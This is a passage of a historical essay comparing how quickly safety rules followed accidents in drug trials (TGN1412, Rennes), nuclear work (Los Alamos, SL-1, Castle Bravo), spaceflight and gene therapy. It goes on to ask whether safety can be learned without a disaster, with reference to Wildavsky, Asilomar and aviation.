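The regulator suspended the trial on 14 March. On 5 April it announced that the manufacturer had made the drug properly and that Parexel had followed the trial plan. Inspectors found some lesser failings, including poor medical records, but no contamination or overdose. The fault therefore had to be in the plan, which the regulator had approved.

The first new constraint came on 1 May, when the regulator stopped approving first human trials of monoclonal antibodies, or of any drug acting on the immune system in a new way, without advice from the Commission on Human Medicines, an expert panel. Companies voluntarily put six such trials on hold. The regulator also reviewed the 40 first trials of monoclonal antibodies that it had approved since May 2004. The Royal Statistical Society pointed out that early public reassurances about the safety of first trials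 had relied mainly on experience with chemical drugs, which gave little information about the safety of antibodies.

Ministers had meanwhile appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine at Sheffield. Its interim report, released on 25 July, made 22 recommendations. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports that one of them was to give the first dose to one person in trials like the one in London, then wait long enough for a reaction to develop before treating anyone else. The group published its final report on 7 December. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) highlights cautious dosing, the sharing of safety information between companies, and regulators' access to independent experts.

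In March 2007, the Royal Statistical Society separately recommended that companies justify the interval between volunteers as well as the dose, and give volunteers the full trial plan. It also said that if anyone foresaw even a remote chance of a cytokine storm, the trial should take place only in a hospital equipped to treat one.

The European version appeared in draft the same month. The European Medicines Agency's *'First-in-man' clinical trials guideline released for public consultation* (2007) describes its subject as "potential high-risk medicinal products", meaning drugs that raised concern because of their mode of action, their target or their poor match with animal tests. The final guideline took effect in September.

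| Step | Date | Time since the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator suspends the trial | 14 March 2006 | 1 day |
| Expert advice required in Britain | 1 May 2006 | 7 weeks |
| Duff group's interim report | 25 July 2006 | 4½ months |
| Duff group's final report | 7 December 2006 | 9 months |
| European draft guideline | 26 March 2007 | 12½ months |
| European guideline in force | September 2007 | about 18 months |

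In sentinel dosing, staff give the drug to one volunteer, watch for a set period and review the results before they treat the rest of the group. If the trial includes a placebo, the first volunteer might receive that instead, and his good health would show nothing about the drug. In London, one of the first four men was randomly assigned to the placebo, which was salt water, so a lone first volunteer would have had a one-in-four chance of receiving it. Trials with a placebo now start by treating two people at once, one with the drug and one with the placebo.

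Sentinel dosing protects only the volunteers treated after the first. At 0.1 mg/kg, the first man in London would have ended up in intensive care even if staff had waited a week before treating the second. Only a lower dose could have protected him. The interval between volunteers also has to suit the drug, because waiting a few hours does not protect later volunteers from harm that takes days to appear.

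### A death in Rennes

In January 2016, volunteers in Rennes, France, were taking BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial that blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. Bial hoped the drug would help with pain and anxiety. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016) report in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, and others had taken the drug with food, all without serious trouble. The investigators then moved on to repeated daily doses.

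Six volunteers took 50 mg a day for five or six days. They developed severe neurological symptoms, and one went into a coma and died, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. Other volunteers had safely taken a single dose of 100 mg, but five daily doses add up to 250 mg, and a drug's effects can build up even when its level in the blood does not.

Companies stopped their other trials of FAAH inhibitors. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that, after nearly 18 months, American and European regulators concluded that blocking FAAH had not caused the harm. BIA 10-2474 had acted on something else in the body. Hundreds of people have taken other drugs of this type without similar harm. This time, animal tests had shown some warning signs. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid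 amide hydrolase inhibition* describes animal deaths in the tests for the highest tolerable dose, and unsteadiness and weakness at doses below the toxic level.

The 2007 guideline did not suit this trial well. It concentrated on drugs that looked unusually risky, but BIA 10-2474 belonged to a class that other companies had already tested in people. It was also written when companies usually tested single doses in one trial and repeated doses in another. By 2016 they often combined these stages in one "integrated" plan, which left little time to study the results of one stage before starting the next. A low first dose would not have helped, since the early doses in Rennes had been harmless. An estimate of how much FAAH the drug blocked would not have helped either, because the harm came from a different target.

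David Jones, a toxicologist at the British regulator, told a 2018 conference that officials revised the guideline because of the death in Rennes, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. Officials released a draft for comment in November 2016, ten months after the accident. They adopted the final text on 20 July 2017, and it took effect on 1 February 2018, two years after the death.

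The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) covers all new chemical and biological drugs apart from advanced therapies such as gene therapy, whether or not they look risky. Several of its provisions bear directly on Rennes:

- Investigators must review the results of single doses before they start repeated ones, and the earlier doses should already have produced as much exposure to the drug as the repeated ones are likely to.
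- The plan must set a maximum exposure for each stage. In setting it, companies should consider the point at which the drug has fully blocked or activated its target and a higher dose would add nothing.
- Dosing stops if a single healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe ones.
- Sentinel dosing applies to each new group, including groups that take repeated doses.

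The dose limit based on the drug's target is probably the most useful rule against a drug like BIA 10-2474. A company cannot calculate a safe dose for an effect it does not know about, but it can avoid doses too high to plausibly add any benefit. Sentinel dosing would have helped in Rennes only if the first volunteer had stayed several days ahead of the others. The guideline lets the company choose the length of that gap but requires it to justify the choice. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for predicting human doses, goes further than the guideline and concludes from Rennes that early trials of drugs that act on the nervous system need to include brain scans.

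### The cost of starting low

The main objection to very low first doses is that they make trials longer and give more people a dose too small to do anything. If TeGenero had started TGN1412 at 0.001 mg/kg and doubled the dose each time, it would have tested seven groups before reaching the dose it gave in London. With eight people in each group, that would have added 56 volunteers to a trial planned for 32. Tenfold steps would have needed only two extra groups, but large steps bring back the danger the low start was supposed to remove.

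How much an ineffective dose matters depends on who takes the drug. A healthy volunteer gains nothing medically from any dose, so an ineffective one takes time and money but deprives nobody of treatment. A patient with advanced cancer may have time to try only one experimental drug, and an ineffective dose could use up that chance.

The European Medicines Agency accepts this part of the objection. In its 2017 guideline, it says that a dose far below the expected active level may be wrong for some patients, and in advanced cancer it allows doses above the highest tested in animals if the company can justify them. Even for healthy volunteers, the agency does not require the MABEL. The first dose should normally be below the level at which the drug is expected to work, and a company may base it on the NOAEL if it understands the target well and has good reason to trust the animal results. This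 seems a fair compromise, but it depends on companies and regulators recognising when they do not understand a drug well enough, and in 2006 both thought they understood TGN1412.

The later history of TGN1412 answers the objection better. TeGenero became insolvent after the trial, and TheraMAB bought the antibody and renamed it TAB08. Using the improved blood-cell test, TheraMAB's researchers found that regulatory T cells respond to much smaller amounts of the antibody than the cells that had caused the cytokine storm did. TheraMAB then began a new trial at a thousandth of the London dose. It enrolled 31 healthy men, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Open Label Phase 1 Pharmacokinetics and Tolerability Study of Single TAB08 Administration*, and raised the dose in stages to a maximum of 0.007 mg/kg. The German medical site DocCheck also reports this maximum.

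None of the men released the cytokines that had caused the inflammation in 2006. At the highest doses, all of them briefly released interleukin-10, a cytokine that calms inflammation, which suggests that their regulatory T cells were active. By Sims's formula, 0.007 mg/kg would occupy roughly 40% of CD28, so her 10% limit for a first dose was somewhat cautious. But the effect TeGenero had been looking for appeared at 7% of the dose it gave in London, so a trial that began at that dose, 0.1 mg/kg, could not have found the useful range.

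TheraMAB then treated 18 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Tyrsin and colleagues, most of whom worked for TheraMAB or advised it, report that some patients had brief fevers and most improved. They acknowledged that the improvement still needed to be confirmed in a blinded trial, which was under way in 2016.

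## How quickly did the rules follow, and was one accident enough?

The European guideline on first doses took effect about eighteen months after the TGN1412 trial. That was slower than the ban at Los Alamos and much faster than the American regulation on stuck control rods, but the ranking of the four cases by speed depends on which date counts as the end of the delay.

| Accident | Work halted | Rule stated | Rule adopted | Rule in use |
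|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotin's accident, 21 May 1946 | Days | 1 week | Within about 7 months | 11 months |
| SL-1, 3 January 1961 | No general halt | 5 months | 10 years | No clear date |
| Apollo 1, 27 January 1967 | 5 days | 4 weeks | 13½ months | 20½ months |
| TGN1412, 13 March 2006 | 1 day | 4½ months | About 18 months | About 18 months |

The Apollo row covers the rule against pressurised pure oxygen on the launch pad, and the TGN1412 row covers the advice to treat one volunteer first. The SL-1 row has no clear date for when its criterion came into use, because many reactors probably met it already.

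The Los Alamos dates are the least exact. Darol Froman, the laboratory's deputy director, prohibited further experiments until staff could run them remotely, and the first remote one took place on 13 April 1947, according to *Lest We Forget*, a letter by Malenfant, a former member of the Pajarito staff. Froman's order has no firm date, but it probably came within days of Slotin's accident, since by 28 May 1946 he had asked for and received safety recommendations from Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room when it happened. The laboratory had a written safety manual by the end of the year.

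TGN1412 has the fastest halt, and Los Alamos is fastest in the other three columns. NASA stated and adopted its rule sooner than the European regulators did, but took longer to put it into use because it had to rebuild a spacecraft and fly it. SL-1 is only about a month behind TGN1412 in the second column, but more than eight years behind in the third. These times also depend on which rule is counted. If the British requirement for expert advice is counted as the rule that followed TGN1412, the time to adoption falls from eighteen months to seven weeks.

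Counting from Daghlian's accident changes the order again. By that count, Los Alamos took nine months to state its rule, longer than any of the others, and about twenty months to put it into use.

### Why some rules came faster

The cases differ most clearly in whether work had to wait for the rule. Froman let experiments restart only under remote control, and NASA postponed crewed flights indefinitely. In Britain the regulator would not approve certain first trials without expert advice, and companies put six on hold. So the people who most wanted to get back to work had a reason to finish the safety measures. After SL-1, the Atomic Energy Commission surveyed the licensed reactors but let them keep running, and no project had to wait for the criteria it adopted ten years later. The halts may not be what sped up the rules, though, because an authority strong enough to stop work can usually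 impose a rule as well.

Having one person in charge clearly helped at Los Alamos. The European guideline had to satisfy many more people, and the European Medicines Agency (2007) received written comments from 57 organisations and held a workshop for about 150 people. But this consultation explains little of the delay, because two-thirds of the eighteen months had passed before outsiders could comment on a draft. The agency's draft gives 22 March 2007 as the date it was approved for release and 23 May as the deadline for comments.

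Even so, Martyn Ward, who headed the British regulator's clinical trials unit, called the speed "probably unprecedented", according to PharmaTimes' *CHMP quick to react on first in man trials*. The Atomic Energy Commission was a single authority that both owned and licensed reactors, yet it took ten years to issue a written regulation. In the meantime, it could probably enforce its rule licence by licence, so a regulation would have been less urgent.

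Whether a rule followed did not depend closely on knowing the cause. People at Los Alamos knew how Daghlian had received his dose, but no ban followed. NASA's review board could attribute the Apollo fire only to "some minor malfunction or failure", as quoted in *Moonport*, a history of the launch site. Immunologists needed years to explain TGN1412. The rule still came in both of these cases.

The cost of a fix mainly affected how long it took to carry out once adopted. Waiting a few hours between volunteers costs very little, while the Apollo changes cost several hundred million dollars, yet NASA adopted its rule sooner. The expensive fixes took time to build. Los Alamos took ten and a half months to get from Schreiber's recommendations to a remote experiment, and NASA took seven months to get from choosing the new cabin gas to launching a crew in it.

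The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) attributes the danger at Los Alamos to wartime urgency. Experimenters could modify a hand-built assembly quickly, and they kept working this way even though Enrico Fermi had warned Slotin that he would be "dead within a year". By the time Slotin died, the laboratory could work more slowly. The lower pressure probably made the ban easier to accept, but reform doesn't always require it, since NASA accepted a delay of nearly twenty months while it was still trying to reach the Moon before 1970.

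The two deaths at Los Alamos also received very different publicity. The official cause of Daghlian's death was "chemical burns". *The blue flash* (Wellerstein, 2016) reports that the laboratory issued a press release almost immediately after Slotin's accident, and that national newspapers had the story by 25 May. There is no sign that anyone outside the laboratory asked for a ban, although the timing fits the idea that publicity forces institutions to make rules. Froman seems to have acted on what his own staff told him.

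### Castle Bravo and Jesse Gelsinger

Two other test-phase accidents had different outcomes. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, the United States detonated a thermonuclear device that used a new kind of fuel. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020).

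This accident had more publicity than any of the four main cases. Within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. But Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes that the United States went on with the rest of the test series. The National Security Archive (2003) recounts that a later moratorium broke down because both sides in the Cold War wanted to resume testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, nine years and five months after Bravo.

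The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space, but not underground. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, President Kennedy proposed this limited ban after concluding that the American programme could continue underground, and the Soviet government accepted because it had concluded the same about its own. The rule therefore came once both governments believed they could keep testing. The nine years between Bravo and the treaty are also an imperfect measure of the lag, since Bravo was only one of many tests whose fallout worried people.

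The response to Jesse Gelsinger's death was much faster. He was 18 when he died in September 1999, four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a disabled cold virus carrying a working copy of his faulty gene. The university's gene-therapy institute said it had stopped the trial "immediately and voluntarily", according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*. In January 2000 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended all the university's gene-transfer trials in people. In March, six months after the death, the government announced a new monitoring plan for the whole field. The FDA also began random inspections of 70 trials, according to Larry Thompson (2000), the editor of the agency's magazine.

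Much of this was enforcement of existing requirements. Researchers already had to have a plan for monitoring safety, but now the FDA would review it before the experiment began, according to California Healthline's *FDA and NIH Roll Out New Monitoring Rules*. They also already had to report harm promptly, but of the 691 cases in which volunteers in gene-therapy experiments died or fell ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, they had reported only 39 on time, according to Distillations. Many trials enrolled cancer patients, so the treatment need not have caused most of these deaths and illnesses. But officials could hardly have noticed a pattern when so few reports arrived on time.

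The reform may not have lasted well either. *Ten Years Later* (Obasogie, 2009), a bioethics commentary, argued that protections for trial volunteers seemed to be weakening again. That is one critic's opinion, but the table of lags does not show how long a rule stays effective.

Both cases fit the explanation that rules come faster when testing is halted. Bomb testing continued after Bravo, and the treaty took more than nine years. The FDA stopped Pennsylvania's trials and had a new procedure within six months. But six cases are very few, and these two differ in other ways. The FDA could act alone, while the test ban needed rival governments to agree.

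### Earlier accidents of the same kind

In three of the four main cases, the rule did not follow the first accident of its kind. We would expect it to if people learn by surviving a first accident.

| Case | Close precursors | Harm they did | From the first precursor to the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 2 (the water tank and Daghlian's accident) | One death, several radiation doses | Nearly 12 months |
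| SL-1 | 1 (ZPR-1) | Four radiation doses | 9 years |
| Apollo 1 | At least 5 oxygen fires | Burns and fume inhalation | 4 to 5 years |
| TGN1412 | None | – | – |

Other people might count the accidents differently. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) lists three before Slotin's, but two of them are bursts from the Dragon machine, and it omits the water tank accident. Dragon's operators released the falling slug with a cord from behind a wall of concrete blocks, so a rule against hand assembly would have applied less directly to Dragon. The Apollo count leaves out Bondarenko's death, which NASA could not have known about.

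TGN1412 is the only case in which the first accident was enough to bring new rules. Even so, doctors had already seen dangerous cytokine reactions in patients given other antibodies. Those reactions are less comparable, because the drugs were different and the patients were ill, but regulators could have treated them as a warning.

### Deaths and survivors

People died in four of the twelve accidents (the four main ones and the eight precursors), and the lasting rule followed all but Daghlian's. Nobody died in the other eight, and the lasting rule followed only one of them, TGN1412.

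This suggests that institutions respond more to deaths than to close calls, but the way the list was made exaggerates the contrast. The seven nonfatal precursors are on it only because a fatal accident came later. When people learn the right rule from a harmless accident, as Oak Ridge staff did after the air bubble in 1968, there may be no later fatal accident to put it on the list. Later accidents also come after more warnings, so it is hard to separate the effect of a death from the effect of repeated warnings.

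Europe's drug regulator did not act faster after a fatal trial accident than after a non-fatal one. Its guideline was in force about eighteen months after the London trial, in which all six men survived, while the revised version took two years after the death in Rennes. The comparison is limited because the 2017 revision covered more kinds of trial and replaced an existing guideline.

Survivors can help write a better rule. Schreiber was working a few metres from Slotin and also received a radiation dose. In a memorandum that Malenfant reproduces in *Criticality Safety*, he warned that remote control alone could have made the accident worse. Slotin had stopped the reaction by flinging the shell away, and a remote machine with no quick way to stop it might have allowed "a real explosion". Schreiber therefore recommended remote control only with a fast and reliable way to stop the reaction.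 He soon took charge of the group that had to build the system.

Investigators could learn from an accident even when nobody survived. The SL-1 explosion killed all three operators and the Apollo fire killed all three astronauts in the cabin, yet investigators worked out what to change, largely from the wreckage. Having survivors also didn't guarantee that the lessons would be applied. Four people survived the ZPR-1 accident, and their laboratory still went on to design SL-1.

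### Rules that people already knew

None of the four accidents revealed an entirely new danger. Some experimenters at Los Alamos had used lifts and automatic shutdown in 1944. Engineers had warned NASA about pure oxygen on the ground, and a textbook had recommended leaving time between volunteers.

JAEA's *SL-1事故* (2012), an entry in a Japanese nuclear glossary, says the SL-1 accident prompted the one-stuck-rod criterion. *Accident Consequences*, a post on the nuclear energy blog Atomic Insights, says the accident led to ensuring that all reactors "adhered to" the criterion. The second account fits better, because some earlier reactors already met it.

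In three cases, the rules did not require a known precaution, so people could follow them and still take a risk that someone had already pointed out. Schreiber wrote that Slotin's demonstration had "nominally complied with" the existing rules. Reviews of the TGN1412 trial concluded that it had satisfied the regulations of the time, according to CenterWatch's *EMEA Tightens Phase I Guidelines*. NASA had not classified the Apollo rehearsal as hazardous.

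The lags in the first table therefore mostly measure how long institutions took to make a known precaution compulsory. When engineers had to develop a new precaution, as NASA did with its oxygen-nitrogen mixture, they spent most of the time on experiments. The lag would probably be longer after an accident that exposed a danger nobody understood or knew how to prevent.

Schreiber doubted that new rules would be enough. He wanted a continuing effort to remind people of the danger, and suggested transferring anyone who stopped being nervous about the work. Pajarito later had eight unplanned bursts despite the regulations, which supports his doubt.

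### What four remembered cases can show

All four accidents are well known partly because a rule followed, so looking only at them makes rules seem to come faster and more often than they do. Suppose ten accidents happen in a new industry. Four lead to rules, after 1, 1½, 2 and 10 years, and the other six never do. A historian who looks only at those four will find a median lag of 1¾ years. There is no median lag for all ten, because more than half never lead to a rule.

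The eight precursors are a partial correction, since these accidents did not produce the later rule. But the four successes and eight failures do not mean that one accident in three leads to a rule. Neither group is a fair sample, because the successes were listed for the rules that followed and the failures for the disasters that followed.

These cases show that institutions can respond quickly to a fatal accident, but don't always do so. A laboratory, a space agency and a drug regulator each stopped work within about a week and had a rule or formal guidance within about eighteen months. A nuclear regulator stated a rule in five months, then took almost ten years to put it into regulation.

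The four cases do not establish a typical speed, because adoption took anywhere from a few months to ten years, three of the cases are American, and two involve the same physics. If Ward was right, the European guideline came unusually quickly even for its field.

A better estimate would start from a list compiled without regard to what happened after each accident, such as the 38 reactor and experiment accidents in the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, or the 691 gene-therapy cases. Researchers would have to follow up every entry to see whether anyone changed a rule, and count the accidents after which nobody did.

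## Can safety rules be learned without a disaster of one's own?

The rules in all four main cases came after somebody had died or nearly died. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought people usually have to learn about safety from their mistakes, provided the mistakes are small. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasted two ways of managing risk. In trial and error, people use a technology and learn from small dangers how to avoid or soften bigger ones. In "trial without error", a position he attributed to David Pearce, nobody may introduce a technology until they have solved the problems it will create. Wildavsky thought that approach would make people less safe.

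Wildavsky reasoned that many hazards come to light only when somebody uses the technology, so forbidding trials leaves them undiscovered. A ban can also push people towards something worse. Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* gives his example of a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If regulators forbid it, manufacturers may replace it with a less understood one. He also argued that making today's safest practice compulsory prevents anyone from finding a safer one. That is an overstatement, because rules can change, as the ones at Los Alamos did.

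Wildavsky limited his argument for trial and error to errors that a society can absorb. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that people can usually react to troubles as they come. But if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

The main objection is that someone has to judge the size of an error before making it, which takes the kind of foresight Wildavsky distrusted. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb and the company behind TGN1412 both judged it badly. Wildavsky's reaction to the Three Mile Island reactor accident illustrates the difficulty. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter dated four days after the accident began, he denied that it refuted him, since accidents are part of life. The accident turned out to be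 one that society could absorb, but engineers did not discover until the 1980s how much of the core had melted.

Opponents of AI regulation now use Wildavsky's argument. The American think tank AEI (2024) cited him in criticising SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It said the bill assumed that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. Wildavsky's argument holds for AI only if the errors people make with it are small enough to recover from.

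### Do organisations learn from failure?

If trial and error works, organisations should perform better after they have failed. In *Failing to learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai tested this on organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004, separating the effects of past failures from those of past successes. They concluded that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run.

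However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates that a statistical method common in this field can produce evidence of learning where there is none. Researchers using the method count an organisation's past successes and failures, then use both totals to predict the next outcome. The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study among several that do this, along with studies of railways, airlines and heart surgeons.

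Suppose a company's fourth and tenth launches fail purely by chance. A statistician groups the launches by how many failures came before them, so launches one to four form one group and five to ten form another. In each group the only failure comes last, after the most successes, so the statistician will conclude that risk rises with past successes. Each failure is also followed by a new run of successes, so failures seem to make later launches safer. Almost any random sequence gives this pattern, because every group except perhaps the last has to end with a failure.

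The usual test of statistical significance is also unreliable for running totals that drift over time. The researchers simulated 1,000 sets of 1,000 attempts, each with a constant 1% chance of failure. Most sets gave a "significant" result, even though the simulation included no learning.

They then analysed American liver transplants, starting with 41,704 operations at centres that had opened since 1989. With the standard method, each earlier death within a day of surgery appeared to cut the next patient's risk of such a death by about 0.17 percentage points. When they replaced the real deaths with random ones, the apparent benefit was twice as large. They also tried a method without this fault, which considered only whether the previous patient at the same centre had died within a day. Across about 111,600 transplants, the next patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher after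 such a death, compared with an average risk of a little over 1%. Deaths further back made no clear difference.

So the hospitals showed no sign of learning from these deaths, but rocket engineers may still have learned from their failures. Transplant patients are very ill, and some die even though the surgeon made no mistake, whereas a rocket that explodes nearly always has a fault for investigators to find. The paper also acknowledges that other features of the earlier studies may have corrected the problem. Madsen and Desai could well be right that people learn more from failures than from successes, but their study is weak evidence for how much more.

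### Learning from near misses

Even if large failures teach more, they also do more harm. Desai himself advised managers to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for major ones, according to *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010).

Airlines have gone furthest in learning without a disaster of their own. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, notes that there were 51 fatal commercial aeroplane accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. Crashes are now so rare that airlines would learn very slowly from crashes alone. The book under review, Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* (2014), describes how airlines learn from flights on which something went wrong but nobody was harmed. Downer thinks staff in operating theatres and reactor control rooms could make more use of their own close calls.

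An organisation can learn from a near miss only if it hears about it, and people may keep quiet if they expect to be blamed. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations really deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but told her that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. In a separate study, Tucker and Edmondson found that hospitals did not learn from the problems their nurses met every day.

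Someone in authority also has to act on the report. At Los Alamos, the experiments done by hand continued after Robert Wilson complained about a near miss.

### The shutdown devices of 1942

Los Alamos could have learned from an experiment in which nobody was hurt. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's group started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite bricks and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The pile had no radiation shield or cooling system, but the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* describes several independent ways to stop the reaction. George Weil moved the last control rod by hand and could push it back in. Another rod would enter automatically if the neutron count passed a set level. Norman Hilberry stood on the balcony with an axe, ready to cut the rope holding back an emergency rod. If all the rods failed, three men on a platform would flood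 the pile with a cadmium solution, which absorbs neutrons.

According to the University of Chicago Magazine, the main system had ten hand-operated rods, any one of which could stop the reaction. The pile would therefore have stayed shut down with nine of them out. SL-1, which started up sixteen years later, could not stay shut down with its central rod out.

Foresight was easier here because the physicists' goal and the danger depended on the same quantity. They wanted a multiplication factor just above 1, and they knew from the same theory that made this seem possible that a higher factor would make the reaction grow faster. They could also approach the dangerous point gradually. Allardice and Trapnell (1946), in *The First Pile*, report that the group built thirty piles too small to go critical before the final one, and that Fermi predicted almost to the brick when the final one would go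 critical. On the day, Weil withdrew the last rod in steps, mostly of six inches or a foot. Below criticality, the neutron count rises after each step and then levels off, and Fermi predicted where it would settle. When the count kept climbing, the pile was critical. The factor reached only 1.0006, about a tenth of the way from criticality to prompt criticality.

Some of the devices operated that day, but none had to stop a runaway reaction. Shortly after 11:35 a.m. the automatic rod slammed into the pile because somebody had set its trigger too low. In the afternoon the group used the emergency rod to end the run. Nobody needed the axe or the cadmium solution, and Hilberry later said he had felt "silly as hell", according to Argonne.

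The group was less careful about where it worked. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, chose the site without telling General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Atomic Energy Commission's historians later called the choice a gamble, because the experiment might have been catastrophic in a crowded city. If Fermi had been wrong about how the pile would behave and the safety devices had failed, the neighbours would have been too close to be safe.

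Fermi's precautions also covered only one experiment, so they were not a lasting rule. Less than three years later, people working for the same bomb project ran the water tank experiment at Los Alamos without any such safety devices.

### Limits on genetic engineering before any accident

Biologists went further in the 1970s and wrote rules for a whole field before anyone was harmed. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different species and putting them into a cell that would copy them. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, said at a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. He urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the work, and Mertz gave up the experiment (Yi,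 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

Berg at first saw no real danger, but by July 1974 he was leading a committee that asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in California to decide whether and how to resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk, on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, staff followed ordinary hospital laboratory practices, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks in rooms kept at low pressure, so that air leaked in rather than out, and they showered before leaving.

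The conference recommended using weakened bacteria as a second barrier, because any that escaped the laboratory would probably die. It advised postponing some experiments, including those that used genes from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins, and those that grew more than ten litres of bacteria able to make something harmful.

Berg and colleagues admitted that they knew little about how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab. They therefore wanted strict standards at first, which scientists could revise as they learned more. Los Alamos and NASA, by contrast, had started with loose practices and tightened them after deaths.

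*Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended, asking how anyone could find out the true danger "without taking a minimum of risk". Containment was a good answer because it let biologists keep learning by trial and error while limiting the harm a mistake could do, as Wildavsky's condition requires.

Three things made the biologists' foresight possible. Pollack could describe a specific way for the experiment to go wrong. Microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous germs, so they did not have to invent most of the precautions. And the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, could make the rules a condition of its grants. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the NIH issued the rules in 1976. It had no authority over private companies. Members of Congress had introduced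 16 bills on the subject by the end of 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

Even with foresight, the NIH rules came five years after Pollack's objection, longer than Los Alamos, NASA or the European regulators took after their accidents. Commercial interest grew in the meantime. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene.

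The NIH tried to test the danger directly by having virologists put tumour-virus genes into bacteria and see whether the bacteria gave animals tumours. Time's *Doomsday* describes the sealed trailer, surrounded by barbed wire, where this "worst case" work was to begin. Grist argues that a true worst case required bacteria likely to thrive and infect. That criticism is fair, because a test with weakened bacteria would mostly show that the weakening worked.

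Wider experience was more reassuring. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some altogether. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot wrote that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. So most of the work was probably never very dangerous, and the original rules were stricter than it needed. This record is less informative about the experiments the conference had asked scientists to defer, because few people had done them.

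### The Wright brothers and Lilienthal

People can also learn from someone else's accident. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made many successful glides before he lost control in 1896, fell and broke his neck. The news prompted Wilbur and Orville Wright to take up flying. They concluded that a pilot had to be able to control the machine before anyone added an engine, because the pilot could then descend slowly if the engine failed.

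The Wright brothers spent years on gliders. Sometimes they flew one from the ground like a kite, so that a crash could damage only the glider. When they went up themselves, they stayed low and flew over soft sand. They also stopped trusting the published figures on how wings behave and built a wind tunnel to make their own measurements. By 1908 they had survived long enough to solve the problem that had killed Lilienthal, but flying still wasn't safe. That year Orville crashed during a demonstration, killing his passenger, Thomas Selfridge.

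Lilienthal's death was useful to later glider builders because the cause was plain and they had to solve the same problem in their own gliders. Early X-ray technicians had no earlier accident to learn from. They tested their machines with their bare hands, not knowing that the rays were harmful, and many later had their hands amputated.

### Why airline safety is hard to copy

Aviation still learns from its accidents, and other industries often take it as a model. John Downer, who studies risk and regulation at the University of Bristol, thinks those industries misunderstand how aviation became safe. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) explains that American regulators expect each critical system on a jetliner to run for an average of more than a billion hours before it fails. Testing one such system for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years.

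Engineers try to get round this by duplicating parts. If each of two engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

But the failures may not be independent. A flock of birds, for instance, can hit both engines. If one engine failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other engine, the chance of losing both rises to about one in a million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Engineers can't be sure they have thought of every such cause, and when the calculated chance is this small, missing one can make the estimate badly wrong.

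Yet jetliners are about as reliable as regulators predict. Downer argues that this is because the predictions really rest on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs very little from one model to the next, so millions of hours of past flights are a good guide to the new one's reliability. They also investigate failures thoroughly and correct the design. Jetliners have rounded windows, for example, because investigators of two crashes in the 1950s found that square corners had helped crack the cabins of De Havilland's Comets.

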